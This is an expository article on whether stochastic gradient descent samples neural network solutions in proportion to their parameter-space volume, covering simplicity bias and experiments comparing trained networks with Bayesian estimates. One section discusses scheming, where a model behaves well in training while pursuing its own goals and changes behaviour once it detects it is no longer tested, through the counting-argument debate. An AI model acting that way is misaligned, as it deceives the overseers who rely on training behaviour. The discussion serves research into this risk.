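# Parameter-space volume and stochastic gradient descent as approximate Bayesian sampling

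## Weights, functions and what volume means

According to the volume hypothesis, when many different solutions fit a neural network's training data, training produces each one with a probability roughly proportional to the share of possible weight settings that compute it. Training would then resemble the much cruder procedure of drawing weights at random and discarding every draw that gets the training data wrong. Researchers took up the idea to explain why large networks do well on data outside their training set. It also matters for AI safety, because some solutions that fit a training signal are not what its designers wanted.

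### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and the weights determine the output, such as the label "cat". The training loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples with known answers. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) defines the loss for classification as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, averaged over the examples. The loss on a single example is close to zero for a confident right answer, about 0.69 for an even split between two labels, and large for a confident wrong answer.

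Training begins with random initialization, which draws every weight from a simple distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then repeatedly picks a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls most steeply, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Researchers in this field usually use "SGD" to include variants such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

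A large network often has more weights than training examples, so fitting the examples does not determine the weights, just as two equations cannot fix three unknowns. Huang and colleagues deliberately trained networks that labelled every training image correctly and most test images wrongly, which shows that bad solutions exist. In a less contrived case, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) trained networks for medical imaging, language processing and other uses several times, changing arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches. The networks did equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data, but differed, sometimes widely, on tests of practically important behaviour outside that source. We would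 expect this variation if training samples from some spread-out distribution over solutions, though it does not show which distribution.

### Prior volume and the posterior

Naming that distribution requires moving from weights to functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map as the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights, θ, the function f that the network computes with those weights. The map is many-to-one. For instance, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, gives a different point in weight space but the same function.

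The prior volume of a function, P(f), is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution compute f, so "volume" is a slightly loose term. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give a practical reason for using a probability instead of ordinary volume. A region in which the network's behaviour stays the same can stretch to infinity, for example along a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank. Its ordinary volume is then infinite, but its probability under the initialization distribution is at most 1.

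One also has to decide when two networks compute the same function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) counts two networks as computing the same function if they agree on a fixed list of inputs, made up of the training set and a chosen test set. This coarse definition makes the probabilities measurable, but it doesn't distinguish networks that disagree only on inputs outside the list.

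Given training data S, Bayes' rule turns the prior volumes into a posterior:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The likelihood P(S|f) measures how well f fits the data. Mingard and colleagues use the simplest version, which is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is then the total prior volume of the functions that fit. The posterior excludes the functions that don't fit and keeps the relative volumes of the rest. Drawing random weights until a draw fits, known as guess and check, samples exactly from this posterior.

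### An example with two weights

A simple example is a single unit with two inputs and two weights that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, and the only inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The output on (1,0) depends on the sign of w₁, the output on (0,1) on the sign of w₂, and the output on (1,1) on the sign of w₁ + w₂. Three binary outputs allow eight labellings. The table lists the outputs in the same order as the inputs above, so 101 means 1 on (1,0), 0 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,1).

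| Labelling | Weights that produce it | Prior volume | Posterior after "(1,0) gives 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | both positive | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 101 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum positive | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 100 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum negative | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 110 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | both negative | 1/4 | 0 |
| 010 | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum negative | 1/8 | 0 |
| 011 | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum positive | 1/8 | 0 |
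| 001 | none | 0 | 0 |

Each fraction is an angle in the (w₁, w₂) plane, measured as a share of the full circle. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, and distance from the origin does not matter because doubling both weights changes no sign. The labelling 111 fills a quarter of the circle and 101 fills an eighth. No weights give 110, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum.

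A theorem in Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, provides a check. For a unit of this type with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight distribution symmetric about zero along each axis, the number of input patterns that give output 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With two inputs, each of the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 should have probability 1/4. The table agrees: 000 has 1/4 to itself, 100 and 010 share 1/4, 101 and 011 share 1/4, and 111 has the rest. (The remaining pattern, (0,0), always gives 0.)

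The theorem does not determine how labellings with the same number of 1s divide the quarter of the volume they share. If w₁ is drawn with three times the variance of w₂, the share of 101 grows to 1/6 and that of 011 shrinks to 1/12. Prior volume therefore depends on the initialization as well as the network, although the choice among reasonable distributions seems to matter little for the larger networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled.

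Suppose the training set consists of the single example "(1,0) gives 1". The labellings that fit it have a total prior volume of P(S) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Dividing their individual volumes by P(S) gives their posterior probabilities, shown in the last column. The posterior also gives predictions for inputs outside the training set. The probability of output 1 on (1,1) rises from 1/2 to 3/4, purely because of how the weight space is divided among the functions, while on (0,1) it stays at 1/2.

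### Three things called a basin

Much of the confusion in this literature arises because authors use "basin" to mean the total volume of a function, a low-loss region or a basin of attraction. The two-weight unit is enough to distinguish the three.

The total volume of a function gathers every weight setting that computes it, wherever those settings lie. For 111 it is 1/4.

A low-loss region is a connected set of weight settings whose loss lies below a stated cutoff. Huang and colleagues use "basin" in this sense, with a cutoff of 0.1, when they measure volumes. If the logistic function converts the unit's w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ into a probability, the loss on the one training example is ln(1 + e^(−w₁)). This loss is below 0.1 wherever w₁ exceeds about 2.25, which has a prior probability of about 1.2 per cent for standard Gaussian weights. The region contains settings that compute 111, 101 and 100,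 so a low-loss region need not belong to a single function.

A basin of attraction is the set of all initial weights from which training ends in a given low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose use "basin" only in this sense. In the example, gradient descent always increases w₁, so with enough steps w₁ ends up above 2.25 from every starting point, and the basin of attraction is the entire plane.

Mingard and colleagues define the probability that an optimiser finds f as the probability that training from a random starting point ends in f. We can calculate this for the unit and compare it with the posterior. The training example has x₂ = 0, so w₂ never changes. Suppose the steps are tiny and training stops as soon as the unit gets the example right. If both weights start negative, training stops with w₁ barely above zero, and the unit computes 100. Over all starting points, training reaches 111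 with probability 1/2, 101 with probability 1/8 and 100 with probability 3/8, while the posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If training continues indefinitely, w₁ eventually exceeds the magnitude of any negative w₂, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

Even here, gradient descent and random sampling agree only on 111, and how they disagree on the rest depends on when training stops. This example is weak evidence about large networks, because an error of a factor of two changes little where volumes differ by many powers of ten. But 100 vanishes under long training, which is a much larger discrepancy than a factor of two. The match between volume and training outcome therefore needs evidence, since it doesn't follow from the definitions.

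A minimum is a weight setting from which no small move lowers the loss. It is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Huang and colleagues connect flatness to volume through the number of dimensions. A region that is 1 per cent wider than another in each of 10,000 directions has about 10⁴³ times the volume, so a slightly flatter solution could be overwhelmingly easier to hit at random. Flatness and volume are still different quantities, because rescaling the weights can change a minimum's flatness without changing the function.

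### The hypothesis and its versions

Valle Pérez and colleagues stated the sampling idea as an informal assumption: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." Scherlis and Belrose later distinguished two versions. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The weaker version applies only between basins, and says that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it, however training behaves inside. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks and find the weaker one reasonable. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses "volume hypothesis" for a different claim, that among weights with zero training error, those that also do well on new data take up a large volume.

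That last statement concerns the landscape, and its truth does not depend on SGD. Explaining why networks generalise also requires a claim about sampling, that training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. "Volume hypothesis" is best kept for the sampling claim, because that claim can hold even if the large-volume solutions are bad. Pakman and colleagues themselves warn against treating volume as a foundation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, which the weight space does not determine. They prefer to explain the large volume of good solutions by networks' bias towards simple functions.

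### Intended solutions and loopholes

Their warning also applies to safety. An intended solution is a function that does what the designers of the training signal wanted, while a loophole solution scores well on the same signal in a way they did not want. The hopeful argument is that training seldom finds loophole solutions, because it finds solutions in proportion to their volume and loophole solutions occupy little of it.

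A similar issue arises in a dispute over scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training while pursuing aims of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a great many goals would lead a system to scheme and comparatively few would not, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same style of counting predicts that networks will memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which they mostly do not. Carlsmith replied that networks' success on new data shows that SGD favours some kind of solution, but not whether schemers are of that kind. He noted that if SGD favours simplicity, it might even favour schemers. His reply seems right as far as it goes. Loopholes need not be rare just because memorising solutions are rare in training, since a loophole can be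 a regular rule that also passes tests on held-out data.

A loophole, meaning an unintended solution that fits the training data, can have a larger volume than the intended solution. In the two-weight example, suppose the designers want a unit that copies its first input, which is labelling 101, and train it only on "(1,0) gives 1". The labelling 111 also fits this example and has twice the volume of 101. If the designers had instead wanted a unit that responds to either input, the volumes would be the same, but 111 would be the intended solution and 101 the loophole.

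In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a standard network on images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A person would sort the images by shape, but the network learned to sort them by position. It passed a test on similar images, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions changed. The example shows that ordinary training can settle on a loophole, though it does not prove that the position rule occupied the larger volume in parameter space, because Geirhos and colleagues did not measure volumes. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in the image, could not have taken this shortcut, so whether a loophole is available can depend on the architecture.

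The argument can also fail when the loophole really does have a small volume, because the posterior also depends on how well a solution fits. With an all-or-nothing likelihood, every solution that fits has the same likelihood, so their relative posterior probabilities depend only on volume. Scherlis and Belrose's strong version instead weights each setting of the weights by its prior density times e^(−L), where L is the total loss. A loophole that fits the training signal better than the intended solution can then make up for a small volume.

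## Random networks and the argument from counting functions

For a small enough network, one can measure how unevenly weight space is divided among functions by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears. The result bears on the dispute over scheming because one well-known argument depends on how many scheming and non-scheming solutions there are.

### A network with seven binary inputs

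Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and a single binary output. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and listing the output for each pattern in numerical order gives a 128-bit string that fully describes the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible strings.

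They drew weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, taking 10⁷ draws in most cases and 10¹⁰ in one. Some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequencies spanned as many powers of ten as the sample size allowed. If every function had the same volume, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions closely followed a version of Zipf's law with no adjustable parameters:

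P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)

where r is the rank. Since ln 2¹²⁸ is about 88.7, the most frequent function has a prior volume of about 1.1 per cent. If the law holds all the way down to the last function, volumes range over about 39 powers of ten. That figure is an extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ draws cannot reveal a probability much below 10⁻¹⁰.

Most of the volume is spread over many functions. On the fitted curve, the million most frequent functions together hold about 16 per cent of it, and it takes roughly 10¹⁹ functions to reach one half. That number is still only about 3 in every 10²⁰ of the functions the network could express.

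The high-probability functions were also simple, all with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, the main measure Valle Pérez and colleagues used. It comes from a compression algorithm that splits a string into words, starting a new word whenever the stretch it has just read has not occurred before, so a repetitive string needs few words. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. The string 010101… has low complexity, although it has as many 1s as 0s. Other measures, such as the size of the shortest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results.

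Direct counting is impossible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probabilities for a convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, using a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Again, more complex labellings were less probable.

### Why a probable function must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a general bound:

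P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's string of outputs. No general method can compute this length, so researchers substitute a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f.

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derived the bound for a broad class of rules that turn inputs into outputs, and tested it on systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading. For a neural network, the rule is the parameter-function map. The bound holds because any probable output has a short description. Given the rule and the set of inputs, a short program can run through every input and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard coding method then assigns each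 output x a code word of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1024 gets about 11 bits. The program and the code word together determine x, so the complexity of x is at most the length of the code word plus a constant. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+constant).

The tabulating program has to contain the rule, so the argument works only if the rule is much simpler than a typical output. Neural networks meet this condition, since "read the weights, fill in the layers, evaluate every input" is a short recipe even when the resulting function is complicated. Dingle and colleagues also tried a rule built from a large random matrix, which has no short description. More than half of its inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of its outputs, but those outputs were not especially simple. A rule can therefore favour a few outputs without favouring simple ones. The bound also does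 not prove that a network has any bias, since it would hold even if every function had the same volume, which is why the counting experiment was needed.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out a large volume for a complex function but allows a simple function to have a small volume or none. A single unit of the kind in the two-weight example cannot compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1" with any weights, although the rule is short to state. When a universal computer runs random programs, the probability of x is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs and has that probability. This lower limit does not carry over to networks, because their weights are not programs for a universal computer.

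*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives a less extreme example from RNA folding. Two folded shapes have the same measured complexity, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other because the rarer shape contains isolated bonds that are physically hard to form. The paper also shows that all outputs at least Δ bits below the upper bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), apart from an unknown constant factor. For Δ = 10 this is 0.2 per cent. A random draw will therefore usually land near the bound, but a function singled out for another reason, such as the danger it would pose, could lie far below it.

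### Changing the strength of the bias

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, a random draw may still be complex, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the volume of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the volume falls slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with complexity 120 together have about 1,000 times the volume of those with complexity 20.

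Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions. They again used seven binary inputs, but with ten layers and tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. Drawing the weights from a wider Gaussian pushes such a network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. With a width of 1, a randomly drawn function was almost equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a width of 8, complex functions dominated. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

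Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random gives test results no better than chance. On simple target functions, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors and typically learned functions more complex than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets grew more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets, so simplicity bias helps only to the extent that the target is simple.

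Larger networks showed the same trend on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A wider spread of initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images, and the wider spread also made complex functions more common among random draws. These networks were too big for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the full Bayesian calculation they had done for the small one, so the evidence here is that the larger networks followed a similar pattern.

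Wide initial weights also introduce a confound, because they change where training starts as well as the prior volumes. In the small network, the prior combined with the data predicted the complexity of the trained functions well, which suggests that the prior accounts for most of the effect. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones. Training did not end in a complex solution, so the architecture seems to matter more than the starting point.

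Most of *Neural Redshift* concerns untrained networks. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for many designs, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured complexity in several ways, including how rapidly the output oscillates across the grid. ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size they tried. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, while operations that multiply internal signals, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. They also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless.

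The architecture also affected what trained networks learned. On a classification task based on modular addition, where the label flips rapidly as the inputs change, a ReLU network could fit the training examples perfectly but fail on new ones. Some networks with a tuned bias towards higher complexity learned the rule. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the training labels matched both. A stronger bias towards low complexity made networks more likely to rely on the colour, which is a loophole if the designers want them to read digits. Networks read the digit best at an intermediate setting of this bias.

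To test whether any of this extends to language models, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, random weights and had it continue a single random word fragment. Its output was more repetitive than random text, and changing the type of unit in the network affected the output's complexity in roughly the same way as in small networks. This is suggestive, but the complexity of one output sequence is a different quantity from the volume of parameter space that produces a whole pattern of behaviour.

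### Counting schemers

Carlsmith's argument from counting goals has two versions. In the strict one, quoted in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer. In the looser version, which Carlsmith relies on more, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it. He concedes that this version is "not especially principled".

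Belrose and Pope built their parody around a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10⁸ pairs of such numbers (counting from 0 to 9,999) and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit a training set of 992 problems, and almost all of those give arbitrary answers to the remaining problems. If SGD picked uniformly among them, a trained network would essentially never get half of the new problems right, yet real networks trained on this task do generalise. The same reasoning implies that wider networks should generalise worse because they can express more functions, but they usually generalise better.

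The parody succeeds against any argument that gives each function the same weight. The Boolean experiment shows why such arguments fail, since even untrained networks with random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

Belrose and Pope go further and blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when nothing favours any of them. The rule's answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, one can give any event a probability of one half by dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't". But this objection doesn't rule out every counting argument. The volume hypothesis also starts from a fixed distribution, in its case over weights, and that choice has a physical basis because initialization draws the weights at random.

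Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who also takes scheming seriously, replied that counting functions is unsound and that he had never meant to do it. He thinks the count should be over parameterizations, the different weight settings or programs that implement a function. The parody then fails at its first step. When a network has to fit points on a line, there may be only one straight-line function, but a great many programs compute it, including any short program for it padded with code that does nothing. Counting them all can give the line more weight than the memorising functions.

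This reply defends counting as a method but makes the conclusion harder to establish. It is plausible, even without studying any network, that schemers can have more goals than other models, but the claim that more weight settings implement schemers is about a particular network and could be false. Hubinger accepted that a prior over functions derived from random weights was the right kind of basis for a count, but he cautioned that it is hard to infer a high-level property like deception from such low-level properties.

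Training data also affect memorising functions and schemers differently, which supports Carlsmith's reply to the parody. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs passes 64 randomly chosen yes-or-no examples with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the data eliminate nearly all of the complex, arbitrary functions. Schemers are assumed to behave well in training whatever their goals, so more examples of the same kind would not eliminate them in this way.

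In a stylised calculation, a count over weights would then depend mainly on whether the machinery of scheming takes fewer bits than the intended goal. Suppose that volume falls as 2^(−K), and that a schemer needs c bits of machinery beyond what any competent model has, plus g bits to specify its goal. Each schemer then has a relative volume of 2^(−(c+g)). At most 2^g goals can take g bits, so the number of possible goals cancels out, and all the schemers with goals of that length have a combined relative volume of at most 2^(−c). A model that pursues the intended goal needs h bits to specify it and has a relative volume of 2^(−h). If c were 50 and h were 80, schemers could have about a billion times the volume of the intended model for each goal length. If the two numbers were swapped, they could have at most about a billionth of its volume. Nobody knows either number for a real system. The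 calculation also treats the simplicity bound as exact, although the schemers' volume could be far below it.

Belrose and Pope give a reason to think that scheming is disfavoured: networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it is no longer being tested. *Neural Redshift* supports the premise about bias for common architectures, though mostly in small networks with two numerical inputs. In a language model, a cue that looks subtle to a person may not be a small change in the model's internal signals. The modular addition experiment also shows that the strength of the bias depends on design choices.

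No one appears to have measured the volume of scheming solutions. The Boolean network is far too small to have goals or reason about being tested. Drawing a large language model's weights at random would practically never produce a competent model, so schemers cannot be counted that way. Scherlis and Belrose's method estimates the volume around one trained network at a time, so a total for schemers would require adding up the volumes of all the regions of weight space that contain them. It would also require a test that identifies schemers, since a perfect schemer and an honest model can give identical outputs on the training inputs.

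## A million trained networks compared with the Bayesian prediction

The uneven volumes found in random networks matter for trained networks only if training preserves them. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network up to a million times from different random weights. They counted how often training produced each function and compared the counts with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior.

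### Counting what training finds

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each to classify MNIST's handwritten digits as even or odd. They used the same 10,000 training images and 100 test images in every run. For each run, they drew new initial weights from a truncated Gaussian and trained with SGD, stopping after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which the network labelled every training image correctly. They then recorded its labels for the test images. They excluded runs that never fitted the training data.

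All the remaining networks agree on the training images, so the 100 test labels are enough to tell their functions apart. These binary labels can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, different strings. The fraction of runs that end in a particular string f estimates P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD finds f given the training data S.

The test set is so small because the method needs some functions to come up repeatedly. The probability of any one labelling shrinks exponentially as the test set grows, so doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. With 200 test images, a comparable experiment would take about 10¹² runs.

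### The Gaussian-process estimate

Mingard and colleagues compared P_SGD with the posterior P_B(f|S). They could not estimate the posterior by guess and check, because a random network of this size would practically never label 10,000 images correctly. They therefore replaced the network with its infinite-width limit, which is a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. Very wide random networks come close to this. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and the output

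f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the weights into unit j, vⱼ is the weight out of it, and φ is the unit's response, such as ReLU. If the weights are independent and random, and each vⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1, the output is a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The same is true of the outputs on several inputs together. Their covariance is K(x,x′), the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random w. For deeper networks, one can work out the covariance layer by layer.

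Conditioning on the training data then takes only algebra. Suppose that the outputs on one training image and one test image each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. If the training output is 1, the test output has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The probability that the test output is positive is then about 98 per cent if ρ is 0.9 and about 72 per cent if ρ is 0.5. The matrix version of this formula handles 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of test outputs from the resulting distribution, labelled each output by its sign, and counted the label strings.

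This calculation works for squared-error loss, the squared gap between the network's raw output and a target of +1 or −1. It keeps functions whose raw outputs on the training images are close to the targets, whereas the all-or-nothing posterior keeps every function whose outputs have the right signs. Mingard and colleagues expect the difference to be small.

### How closely the two agree

Networks trained with SGD mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and functions drawn from the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61 per cent. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD probability and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in each sample. A function's SGD and Bayesian probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. For comparison, the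 average probability over all 10³⁰ labellings is about 10⁻³⁰.

To measure how posterior probability changes with test error, Mingard and colleagues flipped some of the correct test labels at random and estimated P_B for the resulting labelling. The probability fell almost exponentially with the number of errors. More than half of all possible labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three or fewer, but those few have most of the posterior probability. The Gaussian process involves no gradient descent, so explaining why the network generalises on this task does not require a special property of SGD.

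However, the match is less impressive than 913 separate agreements would be. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images gives a good estimate of the probability of a whole labelling. A few hard images produced most of the errors, and ten doubtful images could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings. Much of the agreement therefore arises because SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on the same hard images, which Mingard and colleagues also give as part of the explanation.

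### Other tasks and training methods

The probabilities also correlated on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer, made the function with the fewest errors more probable under both Adam and the Bayesian estimate. We would expect this if architecture affects training largely through the posterior.

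Two further tasks did not involve images. One was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. The other used radar measurements of the ionosphere, 34 per example, with only 301 training examples. The table gives the results with squared-error loss, along with those from an experiment in which a fifth of the MNIST training labels were random. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both the trained and the Bayesian samples.

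| Task | Test error after training | Test error of Bayesian sample | Training probability on shared functions | Bayesian probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST, 20% random labels | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The film-review comparison used only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 Bayesian draws, so some of the missing overlap may come from small samples. On the ionosphere data, the Gaussian process produced nearly every function Adam found, but it put more than half of its probability on functions that did not appear in the Adam runs.

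Most practical classifiers use cross-entropy loss, for which the Bayesian estimate is less reliable. In the posterior P(f)/P(S), both P(f) and P(S) are probabilities that a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions has the right sign in every dimension, and no exact formula exists for them. Mingard and colleagues approximated them with expectation propagation, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor that is easier to handle. This method underestimated the probabilities, so they multiplied them by a constant chosen for each task. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and about 115,000 for the film reviews. After this correction, the results can show whether the SGD and Bayesian probabilities rise and fall together, but they are poor evidence that the absolute values match.

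A check on the small Boolean network described earlier, which allows direct random draws, supports this reading. Expectation propagation greatly underestimated the probabilities when the target function was complex. SGD's frequencies were similar in size to those from direct draws, although training with cross-entropy roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function.

In the two-weight example, the outcome depended heavily on when training stopped, but stopping time had only a modest effect on the MNIST network. Mingard and colleagues trained that network for another 64 epochs after it had fitted its training data. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the test error fell from 2.20 to about 1.7 per cent, and the frequencies moved closer to the Bayesian prediction.

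The choice of optimiser had a larger effect. At a batch size of 128, the test error was 2.63 per cent for Adagrad, 2.20 for Adam, 1.23 for Adadelta and 1.02 for RMSprop, all variants of SGD. The Bayesian prediction is the same for all four, so it cannot account for these differences.

Raising the batch size from 32 to 128 and then 512 increased Adam's test error from 1.13 to 2.20 and then 2.67 per cent. At batch size 512, quadrupling the learning rate, which scales each step, reduced the error to 2.14 per cent, and the most common functions then appeared about as often as they had at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because they are small compared with the many powers of ten that separate good functions from bad ones, though they can still more than halve a network's error rate.

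### Where the match weakens

Mingard and colleagues argue informally that SGD should sample functions roughly by volume. If the volumes of functions differ by many powers of ten, their basins of attraction probably differ greatly too, and smaller influences on training would seldom reverse the order. They compare this with the evolution of RNA, in which shapes encoded by more genetic sequences tend to appear first, long before a population could explore all the alternatives. The comparison suits networks whose training stops as soon as they fit the data, because SGD has no time to reach a steady state.

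On this account, the match should weaken when the volumes are more even, and the experiment with random labels confirms this. Randomising a fifth of the training labels made the posterior less biased towards functions with few errors. Training still found almost all the functions that were probable under the posterior, but about three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that were missing from the Bayesian sample. Their test error was also more than twice as high. The prediction fails seriously here, for a network that matches it well on clean labels.

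Small training sets had a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, functions in the Bayesian sample accounted for only about 40 per cent of Adagrad's probability over the functions it found. The correlation tightened as the training set grew.

Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD and the Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. In this limit, each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so one can calculate the trained function directly. Random starting weights give a distribution over trained functions, from which they drew 10⁷ samples for the MNIST task. The samples missed functions that held 22.5 per cent of the Gaussian process's probability and 34.2 per cent of SGD's, and heavily over-represented one labelling with two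 errors.

This is surprising, because the tangent kernel, unlike the Gaussian process, models gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the tangent kernel's infinitely small steps are responsible. The result also shows why it is worth counting functions, since test error alone would have made the tangent kernel look like the better model of SGD. Its mean test error was 1.69 per cent, compared with 1.88 for SGD and 1.61 for the Gaussian process.

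### Functions too rare to count

The comparison covers only functions that are probable enough to appear in a sample. If SGD finds a function with probability 10⁻⁹, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the function never appears in a million trainings. We could infer little about its probability from its absence, since even a function with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ would be missing about 5 per cent of the time. If a function's Bayesian probability were 10⁻⁹ and SGD found it a thousand times as often, it would still be missing from a million trainings more than a third of the time.

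Mingard and colleagues considered a function's frequency unreliable if the function appeared fewer than ten times. For a function with a probability of 10⁻⁹, ten expected appearances would require training 10¹⁰ networks, which would take more than 300 years at one per second.

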